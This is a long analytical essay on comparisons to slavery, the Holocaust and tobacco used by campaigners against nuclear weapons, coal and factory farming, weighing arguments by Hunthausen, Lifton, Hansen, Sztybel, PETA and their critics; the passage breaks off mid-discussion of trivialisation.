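# Comparisons to Slavery, the Holocaust and Tobacco in Campaigns Against Dangerous Technology, and Their Effects

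## What these comparisons claim and how they work

For decades, campaigners against nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and animal farming have compared what they oppose to slavery or the Holocaust, and the companies behind it to cigarette makers. Some people who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence now draw on the same history. People who make these comparisons think they are accurate, or hope to learn from earlier movements how to win. Critics think the comparisons insult the dead, drive allies away or convince nobody. The debate is hard to follow partly because people lump together comparisons that make quite different claims.

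An atrocity comparison is a claim that a present practice resembles a past mass crime in a way that matters morally. The climate scientist James Hansen made one when he called coal trains "death trains". The journalist Andrew Sullivan made another in 2001, as British authorities slaughtered millions of animals to stop foot-and-mouth disease. He wrote of "a pointless animal holocaust", a claim about how wrong the killing was. *animal holocausts* (Buettner, 2002) takes its title from his phrase.

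An abolition comparison is a claim that a present campaign resembles the movement that ended legal slavery, in its aims, its opponents or its path to success. Some opponents of nuclear weapons call themselves abolitionists, after the organised campaigners who helped to end slavery even though it was old, legal and profitable. They can take encouragement from how that movement won without believing that keeping a warhead is as wicked as owning a person.

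A tobacco comparison is a claim that a company or industry is denying or hiding a harm it knows about, as cigarette makers did. Critics of ExxonMobil make this claim when they contrast its own scientists' forecasts of global warming with its public statements of doubt.

Each claim requires different evidence. Internal memos can prove a tobacco comparison, but they help little in deciding whether a slaughterhouse resembles a death camp. One claim can also be true without the others. American slaveholders defended slavery openly, in print and in Congress, so a great crime can occur without a cover-up. A company can also lie for years about a fairly modest harm.

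### The parts of a comparison

Psychologists who study analogy call the familiar event the "source" and the matter it is used to explain the "target". Here they are called the source case and the target case. People understand an analogy by mapping one case onto the other. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they line up the relations that the two cases share, then match the people and things that play the same roles in those relations.

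Steven Wise, an American lawyer, gives an unusually complete example in his book *Rattling the Cage*, which Buettner examines at length. Wise wanted the law to recognise chimpanzees and bonobos as persons, and he called their abuse and killing genocide. His source cases are the Holocaust and American slavery, and also Rwanda and Kosovo. His target case is the treatment of the two species. He says the shared feature is legal. American law treated slaves as things, Nazi law denied personhood to Jews and others, and present law treats apes as things.

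In this comparison, the apes are the victims, among them Jerom, a chimpanzee at the Yerkes primate centre whose fate opens the book. The people who confine, experiment on or kill them are the perpetrators, and a reader who learns of this and does nothing is a bystander. The remedy is to grant apes personhood, since Wise holds that the lack of it made the earlier crimes possible. He also includes a comparison to abolition within the atrocity comparison, quoting Abraham Lincoln's remark to Congress that "in giving freedom to the slave, we assure freedom to the free".

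These comparisons put pressure on the audience largely by casting them as bystanders. In *Dead-end of Argumentation*, a study of Holocaust analogies in the media, Kuzmina (2024) points to an accompanying premise that standing by makes a person something like an accomplice to genocide. Buettner notes how much Wise gains from using the word "genocide". Nobody disputes that genocide must be fought, so a reader who accepts the term has more or less conceded the argument.

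When people accept one match in a historical analogy, it can influence the other matches they make. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after fighting began in the Gulf War, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked students in California to suppose that someone had likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler. The students then wrote down who or what in the Second World War corresponded to Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush, whether or not they thought the analogy apt. Of the 122 who tried, 42 gave answers complete enough for the main analysis, and 34 of those matched Bush and the United States with a wartime leader and that leader's own country. Of these, 21 chose Roosevelt and the wartime United States, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain. The choice also affected the match for Saudi Arabia. Among students who found a counterpart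 for it, Britain was chosen by 8 of the 16 who had matched the United States with the wartime United States, but by none of the 7 who had already matched the United States with Britain.

These students were asked directly for counterparts, and 39 of the 122 offered none for Bush, so we can't conclude that everyone who hears "Hitler" fills in all the other roles. But people can evidently work out the roles in a comparison without first agreeing with it. A farmer who hears the word "holocaust" applied to his sheds will probably understand that he is being compared to the perpetrators.

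The remedy follows less closely from the comparison. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* summarises the scholar Yuen Foong Khong's idea that, in foreign policy, people use past events to understand and judge a new situation and to predict what action will bring. A past event therefore tends to suggest what to do. Americans who saw Hitler in Saddam wanted to stop him early, while those who saw another Vietnam wanted to stay out. Yet people can draw different advice from the same event. Sullivan concluded from his "animal holocaust" that humans should act as guardians of other creatures, a much weaker demand than Wise's call for legal rights.

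So a listener can accept some parts of Wise's argument and reject others. Buettner thinks that invoking the Holocaust can make people aware of suffering and give them grounds for political action, but she has doubts about Wise's remedy, legal personhood, because it leaves humans deciding which species count, favours the animals most like us, and rests on a Western idea of rights. Another reader might object to the word "genocide", which Wise says he means literally. The United Nations convention on genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Wise responds by citing the Latin root *genus*, a class or kind, and evidence that chimpanzees have a culture. This addresses the group requirement but hardly addresses intent, since a laboratory that breeds chimpanzees for research is not trying to eliminate them. A reader who rejects the word for this reason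 can still think that what happened to Jerom was very wrong.

Many comparisons leave out parts of the argument. Kuzmina's collection includes a tweet that says only that Reinhard Heydrich, architect of the Holocaust, was one of the first heads of Interpol. She reads it as a comment on police brutality in the United States, but its writer doesn't say what the two cases share or what should be done, so readers have to supply both. In the scheme she uses, an argument from analogy has a standpoint, a reason for it, and a premise that the two cases correspond. Speakers usually leave that premise unstated. The common mistake is to assume that things alike in one respect must be alike in others, and it is easy to make when nobody has said which respect is meant. Her collection of 13 tweets and 8 articles is too small to show how common these omissions are.

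### The Holocaust as a standard of evil

An atrocity comparison needs a source case that the audience already agrees about, and in Western public life the Holocaust has become the usual one. The best-known account of this change is a 2002 essay by the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, *On the Social Construction of Moral Universals*. He argues that in 1945 Americans saw the murder of the Jews as one Nazi horror among many, and fitted it into a hopeful story in which Allied victory put such things in the past. Over the following decades, a tragic story replaced the hopeful one. The diary of Anne Frank, the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 and the American television series *Holocaust* in 1978 led audiences to identify with particular victims, and to suspect that ordinary people like themselves could become perpetrators. People came to see the Holocaust as more than an event of its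 own time and place, and began to measure other events against it.

Alexander also saw that the Holocaust can serve as the measure of evil only while people regard it as unlike anything else, yet using it as a measure means likening other things to it. Each new comparison relies on that sense of uniqueness and may also weaken it. People who agree on the Holocaust as the standard can still disagree widely about what compares to it. Buettner quotes the writer Norman Finkelstein, who found it hard to name any political cause that had not made use of the Holocaust, including both "pro-life" and "pro-choice" campaigners.

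### Godwin's law

By about 1990, Nazi comparisons were so frequent in online forums that Mike Godwin, an American lawyer, wrote a mock law about them. As he worded it for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the probability of a reference or comparison to Hitler or the Nazis approaches one as an online discussion continues. He feared that trivial comparisons were obscuring the trauma of the Nazi period. Telling people off had no effect, so he tried a joke that might make them stop and think.

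Godwin's law is a claim about how often people make Nazi comparisons. It doesn't imply that a given comparison is false, or that the person who makes it has lost the argument. The rule that the person loses developed separately on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The glossary entry *Godwin's Law* describes a tradition in many groups that a thread was over once someone mentioned the Nazis, and that person had automatically lost. The Week's *The man who created Godwin's Law against mentioning Nazis in online conversation* reported that Godwin himself meant to expose glib comparisons to questioning. In the Los Angeles Times, he objected to people who used his law to block challenges to institutionalised cruelty. Common Dreams reported that in December 2023 he argued that the law does not discredit comparisons between Donald Trump and Hitler.

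Godwin's law does rather badly even as a claim about frequency. Fariello, Jemielniak and Sulkowski (2021), in *Does Godwin's law (rule of Nazi analogies) apply in observable reality?*, searched 199 million Reddit posts from 2018 for the words "Hitler" and "Nazi". The share of threads containing either word rose at first as the threads went deeper, then fell. The words did not end conversations either. Threads in which someone newly introduced one of them tended to run considerably longer than others, but the same was true of "Obama" and "Republican", so the pattern may not be specific to Nazi references. The study counted words rather than comparisons, and a thread's length does not show whether anyone changed their mind. Finding out how an audience responds to an atrocity comparison requires measuring that response directly.

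### Persuasion, backlash and coalition loss

Persuasion is a measured change in the beliefs, attitudes or policy support of people who hear a message. Backlash is a reaction that the message itself provokes against the speaker or the cause. Coalition loss is the withdrawal of allies, members, funders or partner organisations after a message.

A message can do well on one of these and badly on another, mostly because different people are reacting. Suppose that 1,000 people see an advertisement like those run by the animal rights group PETA, showing camp prisoners beside farm animals. Afterwards, 100 of them are more willing to support a ban on cages and 40 are less willing. An experimenter would report a net gain of 60 people, or six percentage points, and call the advertisement persuasive. But if those 40 include the leaders of two congregations that had promised to lobby for the ban, the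 campaign may be worse off, and the average will not show it. The experimenter would need to track who left for months, usually by checking membership rolls and partner groups' statements.

Persuasion and backlash can occur in the same person. The advertisement may leave someone more troubled about hens but with a lower opinion of the group that paid for it. Researchers would then judge it a success if they asked only about hens and a failure if they asked only about the group.

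### Where the main views part

Some people think the comparison is true and that anyone who sees this should say so, even if doing so has bad consequences. Others think it wrongs the people whose history it uses, either through trivialisation, which makes a past atrocity look smaller or more ordinary than it was, or through instrumentalisation, which uses victims' suffering to serve someone else's cause. Those who take the abolition of slavery as a model care less about whether two wrongs are equal than about how the earlier campaigners won. Still others would avoid slavery and the Holocaust and compare the technology to tobacco, where the accusation is narrower and can be proved with documents. Part of this disagreement is moral and can't be settled by experiment, but much of it is about facts, namely whether such comparisons change minds, whether they provoke backlash and drive away allies,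 and whether audiences in Germany or Israel react differently from those in the United States. A campaigner who thinks the comparison is true might still drop it on learning that it drives allies away, but evidence that it works gives no reason to accept it to a critic who thinks it insults the dead.

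## The view that the comparison is true and should be said

On 12 June 1981, Raymond Hunthausen, the Catholic archbishop of Seattle, told a Lutheran synod that Trident was "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound". Trident was the US Navy's new nuclear-missile submarine system, based about 20 miles west of Seattle.

People who make atrocity comparisons because they believe them to be true think that whatever made the past event a crime is also present in the practice they oppose, though they rarely think the two cases are identical. They also think that anyone who sees this but uses a milder phrase is being dishonest. They have argued this about nuclear weapons, animals and coal, with uneven success.

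### Trident and its neighbours

People who repeat Hunthausen's phrase often leave out his reason for choosing Auschwitz. Eiger (2021), who works for a group that campaigns against the submarines, quotes him as pointing to the "massive cooperation required in our area" and the "enormous sinful complicity" behind the eventual incineration of millions. His comparison was therefore partly about the people who lived nearby. The activist Bill Moyer, whom Eiger also quotes, said that people living near Auschwitz didn't want to know what was going on there.

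The comparison also had roots in law. In Satyagraha Foundation's *Life at Ground Zero of the Nuclear Arms Race*, a participant in the Trident protests traces it to the trial of three men who poured blood on secret military files in Hawaii in 1972 to protest the Vietnam War. Two lawyers who had prosecuted Nazis at Nuremberg defended the men, arguing that they had acted to expose war crimes. Robert Aldridge, who designed missiles for Lockheed, attended the trial. He concluded that Trident, which was accurate and fast enough for a first strike, was also a war crime, and he resigned. He then warned the activists Jim and Shelley Douglass, whose campaign at the base later won Hunthausen's support. On this account, the protesters were judging their own government by a standard it had helped write for the Nuremberg trials.

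Hunthausen was gentler with individuals than his phrase suggests. In an interview, the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) asked what he would say to a woman who drove to Boeing every morning to draft plans for the cruise missile. He said he would not try to "lay a guilt trip" on her, but would ask her to read and reflect on the American bishops' letter on war and peace. Most people would speak more harshly to someone drawing plans for a crematorium. He may have thought that blame for the weapons was spread too widely to single her out. The Christian Century (2018) reports that he said in 1981 that "each of us has a personal responsibility for nuclear arms". He included himself, and in 1982 he announced that he would withhold half of his income tax in protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Bishop' Is Outspoken Liberal* (1986).

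### Doubling

Unlike Hunthausen, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton tried to explain how decent people come to do such work. He had studied the doctors at Auschwitz, who took part in "selections", deciding which prisoners would go to the gas chambers. Many had been ordinary physicians and went home on leave to families they loved. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton (1986) called the process that made this possible "doubling", in which a person's self divides in two and each part can function as if it were the whole.

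A doctor newly arrived at Auschwitz first felt shock and dread, including fear of his own death, because what he saw was unlike anything in his previous life. One doctor, whom Lifton calls Ernst B., said that a person could react there like a normal human being only for the first few hours. A doctor who stayed then formed a second self, the "Auschwitz self", which could deal with everything in the camp. He kept his earlier self because he needed it to keep thinking of himself as a humane physician, husband and father.

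Lifton calls what came next the transfer of conscience. The doctor still had a conscience, but at Auschwitz he judged himself by the camp's standards, such as duty, loyalty to the group and "improving" conditions for prisoners, and he could meet those. He knew that he selected people but did not interpret selections as murder, and his earlier self disowned whatever the Auschwitz self had done.

Doubling differs from multiple personality, which usually begins in childhood and in which the selves often don't know about each other. Doubling also varied from doctor to doctor. In *The Psychology of Genocide*, the part of the book that sets out the theory, Lifton says Ernst B. limited his doubling by avoiding selections. Lifton thinks even Josef Mengele, who took to the camp easily, needed a second self, since he befriended children and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself. Although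 much of the process happens outside awareness, Lifton considers it a choice and holds the doctors responsible for it.

He then applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In his example, a physicist who loves his family and hates violence develops a "nuclear-weapons self" that helps to build warheads, argues that national security requires them and may even work out theories of limited nuclear war. His decency at home makes this easier, because he can claim the same humanity for his work. Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, extended the account to strategists. Their conscience becomes tied to the weapons programme, so they come to see doing the job well as the moral thing to do. Colleagues who share their unexamined assumptions help to sustain this, as does the belief that the Soviets are evil and the Americans good.

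In 1990 Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen published a book based on the parallel, *The Genocidal Mentality: Nazi Holocaust and Nuclear Threat*. According to an admiring reviewer for Publishers Weekly, the book likened the leading physicists and think-tank experts who coldly planned annihilation to the German doctors who had supervised extermination. It also compared the way nuclear states dulled public awareness by calling their stockpiles "preventive" with the Nazis' concealment of their killing, and described both enterprises as drawing in society as a whole. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found the analogy overblown but praised the account of how weapons laboratories recruited idealistic young physicists, among them Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who went to the Livermore laboratory for more challenging work.

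Doubling is a plausible account of how good people do terrible things, but finding it in a laboratory doesn't show that the laboratory is doing anything terrible. Lifton himself writes that doubling is present to some degree in most if not all lives. An emergency surgeon probably has a working self that feels less than the one at home, and patients benefit from it. Whether a physicist's second self serves a crime depends on whether building the weapon is a crime, and we can't learn that from psychology. Psychology may not even be the best explanation of why people built the weapons. A short review, also titled *The genocidal mentality*, gives more weight to politics, above all the race to beat Germany to the atomic bomb and then the fear that Russia would develop the hydrogen bomb.

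Lifton has always denied calling weapons scientists Nazis. In *Bearing Witness*, the afterword to his study of the doctors, he writes that "We are not all Nazis", because the accusation would erase moral distinctions that people need. The writer Ian Buruma did not believe him. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in January 1991, Buruma pointed out that Lifton and Markusen had opened a chapter with Hunthausen's sentence about Trident and Auschwitz, then said that one cannot equate the two, then said that there were "certain parallels". He asked, "Now where does that leave us?" This complaint does not refute Lifton's narrower claim, which is about a mechanism that different people can share. But a reader who sees the subtitle and that epigraph will naturally infer the broader claim.

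### Animals, and the premise about suffering

Anyone who makes these comparisons has to assume that the present victims matter morally. Lifton and Markusen wanted people to develop a "species self", a sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, so that an American would give a Russian's death its full weight. *The Counterculture's New Mind*, a hostile review in First Things, joked that radical ecologists would soon denounce this as speciesism. Defenders of animals do make roughly that charge, because they think concern should extend beyond humans.

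The best-known version of their premise comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which argues that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the race or species of those who suffer. If farms and laboratories inflict severe suffering on animals for reasons that nobody would accept if the victims were human, such as cheaper meat, then by this premise what they do is the same kind of wrong as atrocities against people. The premise doesn't imply that a hen's life is worth as much as a person's, or that hens suffer in all the ways that people do.

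Isaac Bashevis Singer, the Polish-born Yiddish novelist, wrote more starkly that all men were Nazis in their behaviour towards creatures, and that life for animals was "an eternal Treblinka", after the death camp in Poland. Both lines come from his fiction, where they are the thoughts of Jewish men who had lost their families to the Nazis. Campaigners usually quote them as Singer's own opinion, which is not much of a distortion, since he was a vegetarian who said similar things in his own name.

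In *The Dreaded Comparison* (1988), Marjorie Spiegel compared the treatment of animals to the enslavement of Black people in America, including the branding, the muzzles, the transport and the breaking up of families. She thought both rested on the same relation, in which an oppressor regards another being as his to use. In her view, people find the comparison offensive only because they have already accepted a low opinion of animals.

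*Can the Treatment of Animals Be Compared to the Holocaust?* (Sztybel 2006) is the most systematic defence of the comparison. David Sztybel is a philosopher whose father fled the Polish town of Zamość as a very young child in 1939, as German planes bombed it. Sztybel complained that writers had often made the comparison without working it out in detail. He thought Charles Patterson's *Eternal Treblinka* (2002), which takes its title from Singer's line, came closest but was indirect. Patterson wrote mostly history, covering eugenics, the Chicago slaughterhouses that he thought had inspired the methods of the Holocaust, and the lives of Jewish and German animal activists. Even if Patterson is right about Chicago, using those methods on animals may not have been wrong.

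Sztybel lists 39 similarities. Nineteen concern what the victims undergo, eight the machinery that does it to them, seven the people responsible and five the beliefs that support it. For example, the Nazis moved people in cattle cars without food or water, and farmers still move cattle that way. Guards at Auschwitz replaced names with numbers, as laboratories do. The Nazis tore children from their parents, and dairy farmers send male calves to auction at a day old. An animal scientist who advised the veal industry warned against letting the calf and its mother bond, because the cow would try to break down fences to reach it. The chicken producer Frank Perdue called his farm "chicken heaven" while keeping 27,000 birds in each shed. Sztybel compares this to the claim that Auschwitz had Olympic-sized swimming pools.

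Other points are weaker. People have called both camps and factory farms "hell", but people call many things hell. Sztybel likens the Nazi takeover of German schools to the lack of animal ethics in the public school curriculum. He also says that the Nazis made soap from Jewish remains, but historians at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had already rejected the claim that they did so on any large scale.

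The Nazis deliberately handled people by methods that farmers use on livestock, so the two treatments were bound to look alike. Many of the 39 points follow from this one cause, which makes the length of the list less impressive than it looks. A critic can accept every point and reply that the crime was to treat people like animals. Leon Kahn, whom Sztybel quotes, seems to have felt this when he watched a massacre of Jews in a graveyard and thought that these were "people, not animals to be slaughtered". Sztybel also records the opposite response from Edgar Kupfer, who wrote on the wall of a hospital barrack after his liberation from Dachau that he refused to eat animals because he had suffered so painfully himself that he could feel the pain of others. A group of Warsaw ghetto survivors in Israel came to find the animal market and the abattoir uncomfortably like what they had been through.

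The list can't show which of these witnesses drew the right lesson, and Sztybel doesn't claim that it can. He sets aside whether discrimination against animals is justified, so readers who disagree about animals can still accept his list. But the list shows only a resemblance, and he still needs the premise about suffering to show that the resemblance matters morally.

Some opponents turn the comparison against animal advocates by saying that the Nazis were friends of animals. In August 1933 Hermann Göring banned vivisection in Prussia and threatened to send offenders to a concentration camp. Sztybel answers that the Nazis came nowhere near abolishing meat, hunting or even animal experiments, and that they attacked vivisection partly because they thought of it as a Jewish profession. He could also have argued that how the Nazis treated animals has no bearing on whether battery cages are cruel.

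### Hansen's coal trains

James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified in 2007 against a proposed coal-fired power plant in Iowa. He described driving from his hometown past trains parked end to end for most of 20 miles, with half of their cars full of coal. If the country could not stop building such plants, he said, the coal trains would become "death trains". He called them as gruesome as boxcars on their way to crematoria, and said they would be carrying countless species that nothing could replace.

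The National Mining Association, the coal industry's trade group, wrote to Hansen in protest. ThinkProgress' *Hansen stands by coal train/death train analogy* quotes the letter, in which the association's president said the comparison with "the systematic extermination of European Jewry" was "both repellent and preposterous" and that Hansen owed an apology to the "hard-working men and women" of the coal and railroad industries. Hansen replied in November that nothing in the paragraph was scientifically invalid, and wrote, "If this paragraph makes you uncomfortable, well, perhaps it should."

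Hansen had compared trains and their consequences, without mentioning miners or railway workers. The association matched them to the perpetrators anyway, much as the students asked about Saddam Hussein and Hitler went on to find counterparts for everyone else. Hansen's reply did not address the association's complaint. He defended the forecast of extinctions, which his critics had not disputed in the passage quoted, but did not discuss whether burning coal resembles murder. The ThinkProgress writer agreed with Hansen about the climate science, and cited an estimate by the UN's climate panel that 40 to 70 per cent of the species assessed could die out without a quick change of course. He saw no need for an apology, especially to an industry group that had worked to block action on warming, but he called the phrase "very loaded" and thought everyone should be cautious about it.

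The premise about suffering also fits this case badly. A species doesn't suffer, though its members may, and many of the species at risk are plants. Hansen could have counted the people whom heat, drought and floods would kill, and the comparison would then have relied on a more familiar premise. To accept the comparison as he made it, a listener has to believe that losing a species is a horror on the scale of murdering a people, and he didn't argue for that.

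### Why say it aloud

Even if one of these comparisons is true, it doesn't follow that anyone must make it. Hunthausen could have been honest without mentioning Auschwitz, by telling the synod that the submarines might burn millions of people and that everyone around Puget Sound was helping.

His admirers answer that people had heard the plain facts for years without taking them in. Eiger writes that Hunthausen "made the invisible visible", so that people had to face what it meant. Lifton, in his letter, quoted the Enlightenment slogan "Dare to know!" and added "Dare to oppose!" These are good reasons to speak up about the weapons, but they support the comparison in particular only if it reaches people whom the plain facts do not. Evidence about audiences can show whether it does.

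Sztybel's argument doesn't depend on the audience. He thinks the comparison follows from the belief that animals are victims of oppression, so someone who holds that belief and avoids the comparison is concealing part of it, and a critic who demands silence is asking them to conceal it. He calls it intolerant to forbid people to state what their view implies. This is a good defence of the right to make the comparison but a weaker argument for making it, since people leave many implications of their beliefs unsaid, out of tact or because something else needs saying first.

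He thinks speakers should not call the Holocaust less significant than the killing of animals on the grounds that more animals die. They should also not discount survivors' feelings for the relatives they lost, or say that the Holocaust is over and attention should move on. He thinks a speaker who keeps to these limits can avoid belittling the dead, though many people reject the comparison however carefully someone makes it, because they think it wrongs the Nazis' victims.

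### Intent

Critics of *The Genocidal Mentality* objected most strongly to its comparison on the question of intent. Buruma wrote that many Nazi doctors believed killing Jews was necessary for racial hygiene, while there was no evidence that any nuclear scientist thought killing Russians was good in itself. He considered this difference so fundamental that it made the psychological parallels irrelevant. The *First Things* reviewer likewise distinguished taking part in a horrible regime's crimes from deterring such a regime's aggression.

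Lifton replied that intent becomes obscure in both cases. Drawing on his own interviews and those of the psychologist Steven Kull, he said that leaders who spoke of preventing war also believed in American superiority and had specific plans for using the weapons. He added that even the Nazis had decided to kill all the Jews only in 1941, for reasons that historians still found mysterious. Buruma called this last point a red herring, and he seems right. Historians may argue about when the Nazis decided on total extermination, but they don't doubt that the Nazis wanted to kill Jews. Lifton shows that nuclear planners had mixed motives, but not that they wanted the deaths.

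A rough test of intent is whether the plan would have failed if the victims had lived. The Nazi plan would have failed. Nuclear deterrence succeeds only if nobody fires, so the survival of Soviet citizens was consistent with its success. A coal company's plan would also succeed if every species survived. Meat production requires the animal's death, so the killing is fully intended, but the farmer does not want to eliminate chickens as a species and breeds more of them every year.

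This makes slavery a closer match for farming than the Holocaust is. Slaveholders didn't want their slaves to disappear either. They treated people as property to get labour and profit. Sztybel does list genocide among his 39 points, but there he has to turn from farms to the extinction of wild species through hunting and habitat loss. He generally answers objections of this sort by saying that no analogy is perfect. He thinks the core of both cases is a willingness to harm a class of beings because they are different, which doesn't require any wish to exterminate them. A farmer might say that he has nothing against chickens and harms them only because people want to eat them, and a slaveholder could have given much the same defence.

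For coal, the objection largely succeeds. A company that sells a product knowing it will cause extinctions may be acting very badly, but it acts recklessly or with indifference, and the Holocaust is a poor model for that. Hansen's defenders can correctly say that an extinct species is just as extinct whatever anyone intended. That is a reason to stop selling coal, but it doesn't make the people who run coal trains similar to those who ran the Nazi camps.

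### Threats, risks and deterrence

The Germans murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, while Trident submarines have never fired a missile in war. It seems odd to compare a completed crime with something that may never happen, and Hunthausen himself used the word "eventual".

Catholic opponents of nuclear weapons answered that the crime had already begun. In his speech, Hunthausen quoted the Jesuit Richard McSorley, who said the root of violence in American society was "our intention to use nuclear weapons". Thomas Gumbleton, a bishop and friend of Hunthausen's, told Eiger in 2021 that every member of a Trident crew must be ready to obey an order to launch, and that this commitment is in itself an "absolute sin". The reasoning is that if burning a city is wrong, so is sincerely intending to burn it under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise.

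The philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed that step in 1978. He allowed that it is ordinarily wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, but argued that a threat to retaliate may prevent the attack that would trigger it. Forming the intention to retaliate could then save millions of lives. People who judge by results will probably accept this, but those who think that intentions are good or bad in themselves won't.

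One could also defend the comparison by multiplying the risk by the harm. If the chance of a nuclear war in any year is one in a hundred and such a war would kill 500 million people, the expected toll is five million deaths a year, close to the six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered in total. This is a good reason to treat the weapons as an emergency. But most people distinguish murder from risking deaths, even when the risk is large and taken for a poor reason. The calculation also leaves out the wars that the weapons may have prevented. If they prevented enough of them, they have saved more lives than they would be expected to take.

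Buruma thought the nuclear balance had probably saved the world from devastation and helped to break up the Soviet empire, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. The American bishops had taken a middle position in their 1983 letter, ruling out certain uses of nuclear weapons while giving "conditional moral acceptance for deterrence". Hunthausen was less accepting of deterrence. He said in the 1981 speech that the security of people of faith "lies not in demonic weapons", a line quoted in his National Catholic Reporter obituary (2018). He also denied that the weapons were there for defence, and said that they protected America's "privileged place in the world". He conceded that giving them up meant risking everything, but thought the country was already doing that by keeping them.

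Lifton might reply that the Nazis also believed they were defending themselves. He describes how they saw Jews as carriers of a "germ of death" that threatened the life of the nation, and he warns that Americans and Soviets could come to see each other in the same way. But the threat from Jews was imaginary, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. A sane and well-informed person could therefore take a job at the Trident base in the hope of preventing a war, but no such person could have worked on the selection ramp in the hope of saving lives overall. Someone who is certain that deterrence will fail may still find the word "Auschwitz" apt, but anyone less sure has reason to find it unfair to the people at the base, however much they fear the submarines.

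None of this helps defenders of factory farming, because the animals are dying now. In 1987 the philosopher Steve Sapontzis, whom Sztybel quotes, estimated that about five billion mammals and birds were killed each year in the United States.

### Species membership

The dispute over animals is mostly about whether it matters that the victims aren't human. The philosophers Leslie Francis and Richard Norman thought it did, writing in 1978 that the liberation of Black people, women and gay people had a moral importance that a movement against cruelty to animals could not have, and that equating them trivialised the human movements. Robert Nozick remarked that animal rights seemed "a topic for cranks", and that cranks are recognisable by their lack of proportion.

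Sztybel says these critics assume what they need to prove, because the campaign isn't disproportionate if animals matter as much as campaigners think. Many defenders of animals go further and use what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases, which Sztybel mentions only in passing. If a critic says animals count for less because they can't reason or speak, these defenders reply that some humans can't either, including infants and people with severe dementia. The critic must then either count those humans for less or give up reason and speech as the test. The first choice has a grim precedent in the Nazis' killing of some 70,000 people whose lives they judged unworthy of living because of mental or physical disability. Most people recoil from the idea of experimenting on humans with capacities no greater than an animal's, but Sztybel names one contemporary philosopher, R. G. Frey,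 who was willing in principle to allow it.

Critics usually reply that how a being should be treated depends on its kind. A baby belongs to a kind whose members normally grow up to reason and live by moral rules, and a pig does not. These critics have to explain why a being's treatment should depend on abilities that others of its kind have and it lacks. Other critics appeal to the bond between humans, which they compare to the bond that leads parents to put their own children first. That bond may justify saving a person before a dog, but preferring one's own children doesn't entitle anyone to cage the neighbours' children. Neither reply makes it plausible that animal suffering counts for nothing, and few critics claim that it does.

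They have a better argument, which is that the two kinds of suffering are not alike. A prisoner at Treblinka could know that her family was dead, that she would be next and that the killers meant to leave none of her people alive. A hen can't suffer in that way, whatever she endures in a cage. So someone can accept that equal suffering counts equally and still think that one murder in a camp was far worse than one death in a slaughterhouse. The campaigner then has to rely on numbers. Five billion deaths a year add up to a great deal, even if each counts for a tiny fraction of a human death. But Sztybel says that no comparison of numbers can change the supreme gravity of the Holocaust, and that suggesting otherwise is offensive. It is hard to see how someone who weighs suffering in this way could refuse to add it up.

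## The view that the comparison wrongs the people whose history it uses

In 2003 PETA began touring the United States with "The Holocaust on Your Plate", an exhibit that paired photographs from Nazi camps with photographs from farms. In *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* (Journal of Applied Philosophy, 2024), Cantens describes a panel with an emaciated prisoner on the left and a cow with protruding ribs on the right. According to the accompanying text, 12 million people had died in the Holocaust, and Americans killed the same number of animals for food every four hours. That is about 26 billion animals a year, but Cantens gives 9.6 billion as the number of land animals killed in 2021, so PETA was presumably also counting fish and comparing them one for one with people.

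People who object to such comparisons on behalf of the dead and their descendants make three charges, often together. They say the comparison trivialises the victims' suffering, uses it to serve another cause, and dehumanises people whose persecutors called them animals by setting them beside animals again. A speaker can be guilty of one of these without being guilty of the others. Critics can make any of these charges and still accept that the two cases are alike in some ways.

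### Trivialisation

*Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous*, by Edna Friedberg, a historian at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, was published by the museum and gives examples from both sides of American politics in 2018. Conservative commentators compared students from Parkland, Florida, who were campaigning for gun control, to the Hitler Youth. A former head of the CIA posted a photograph of the railway tracks into Auschwitz-Birkenau to protest against federal policy on migrants. Friedberg also lists "the Holocaust on your plate" among her examples.

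Friedberg points out that survivors are still alive and their memories are not "abstract tragedies on call to win an argument or an election". She thinks crude analogies demean the dead. She also thinks they harm everyone else, because people who reduce the Holocaust to a morality tale lose sight of "the ordinary human choices that made genocide possible". Her last complaint, that such analogies shut down discussion, is a claim about their effects that researchers could test.

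She doesn't argue for a general ban on comparisons, though her title suggests one. She calls comparison a natural impulse and objects mainly to "careless" and "grossly simplified" analogies. She also makes a comparison with the present herself, using Weimar Germany as an example of what can happen when the political centre fails. Someone who sets out the likenesses and differences at length, as Sztybel did, could fairly claim that her complaint doesn't cover him, but PETA couldn't claim the same for its panels.

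Trivialisation can mean making the atrocity look smaller. Sztybel answers this charge much as he answered the complaint about disproportion, by saying that the objector is the one who trivialises harm, in this case the harm done to animals. But this will satisfy only people who already agree with him about animals. To anyone else, PETA's arithmetic equates the murder of 12 million people with the killing of animals by the meat and fishing industries in a single afternoon.

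The charge can also mean that the comparison strips away what was particular to the atrocity, an objection that doesn't depend on how much animals matter. Roberta Kalechofsky, a Jewish writer and animal rights activist, raised it in *Animal Suffering and the Holocaust* (2003). If every atrocity becomes a holocaust, she wrote, then each victim becomes a metaphor for any other, and "History is obliterated in a wash of metaphors". Davis's *The Holocaust and the Henmaid's Tale* defends the comparison, but it quotes this passage and gives an example that supports Kalechofsky's point. Grover Norquist, who campaigns against taxes in the United States, said in a radio interview that the reasoning that permits higher taxes on a rich minority also permits the Holocaust. Elie Wiesel, who survived Auschwitz, said he could no longer use the word "Holocaust" after hearing a television commentator apply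 it to a sports team's defeat.

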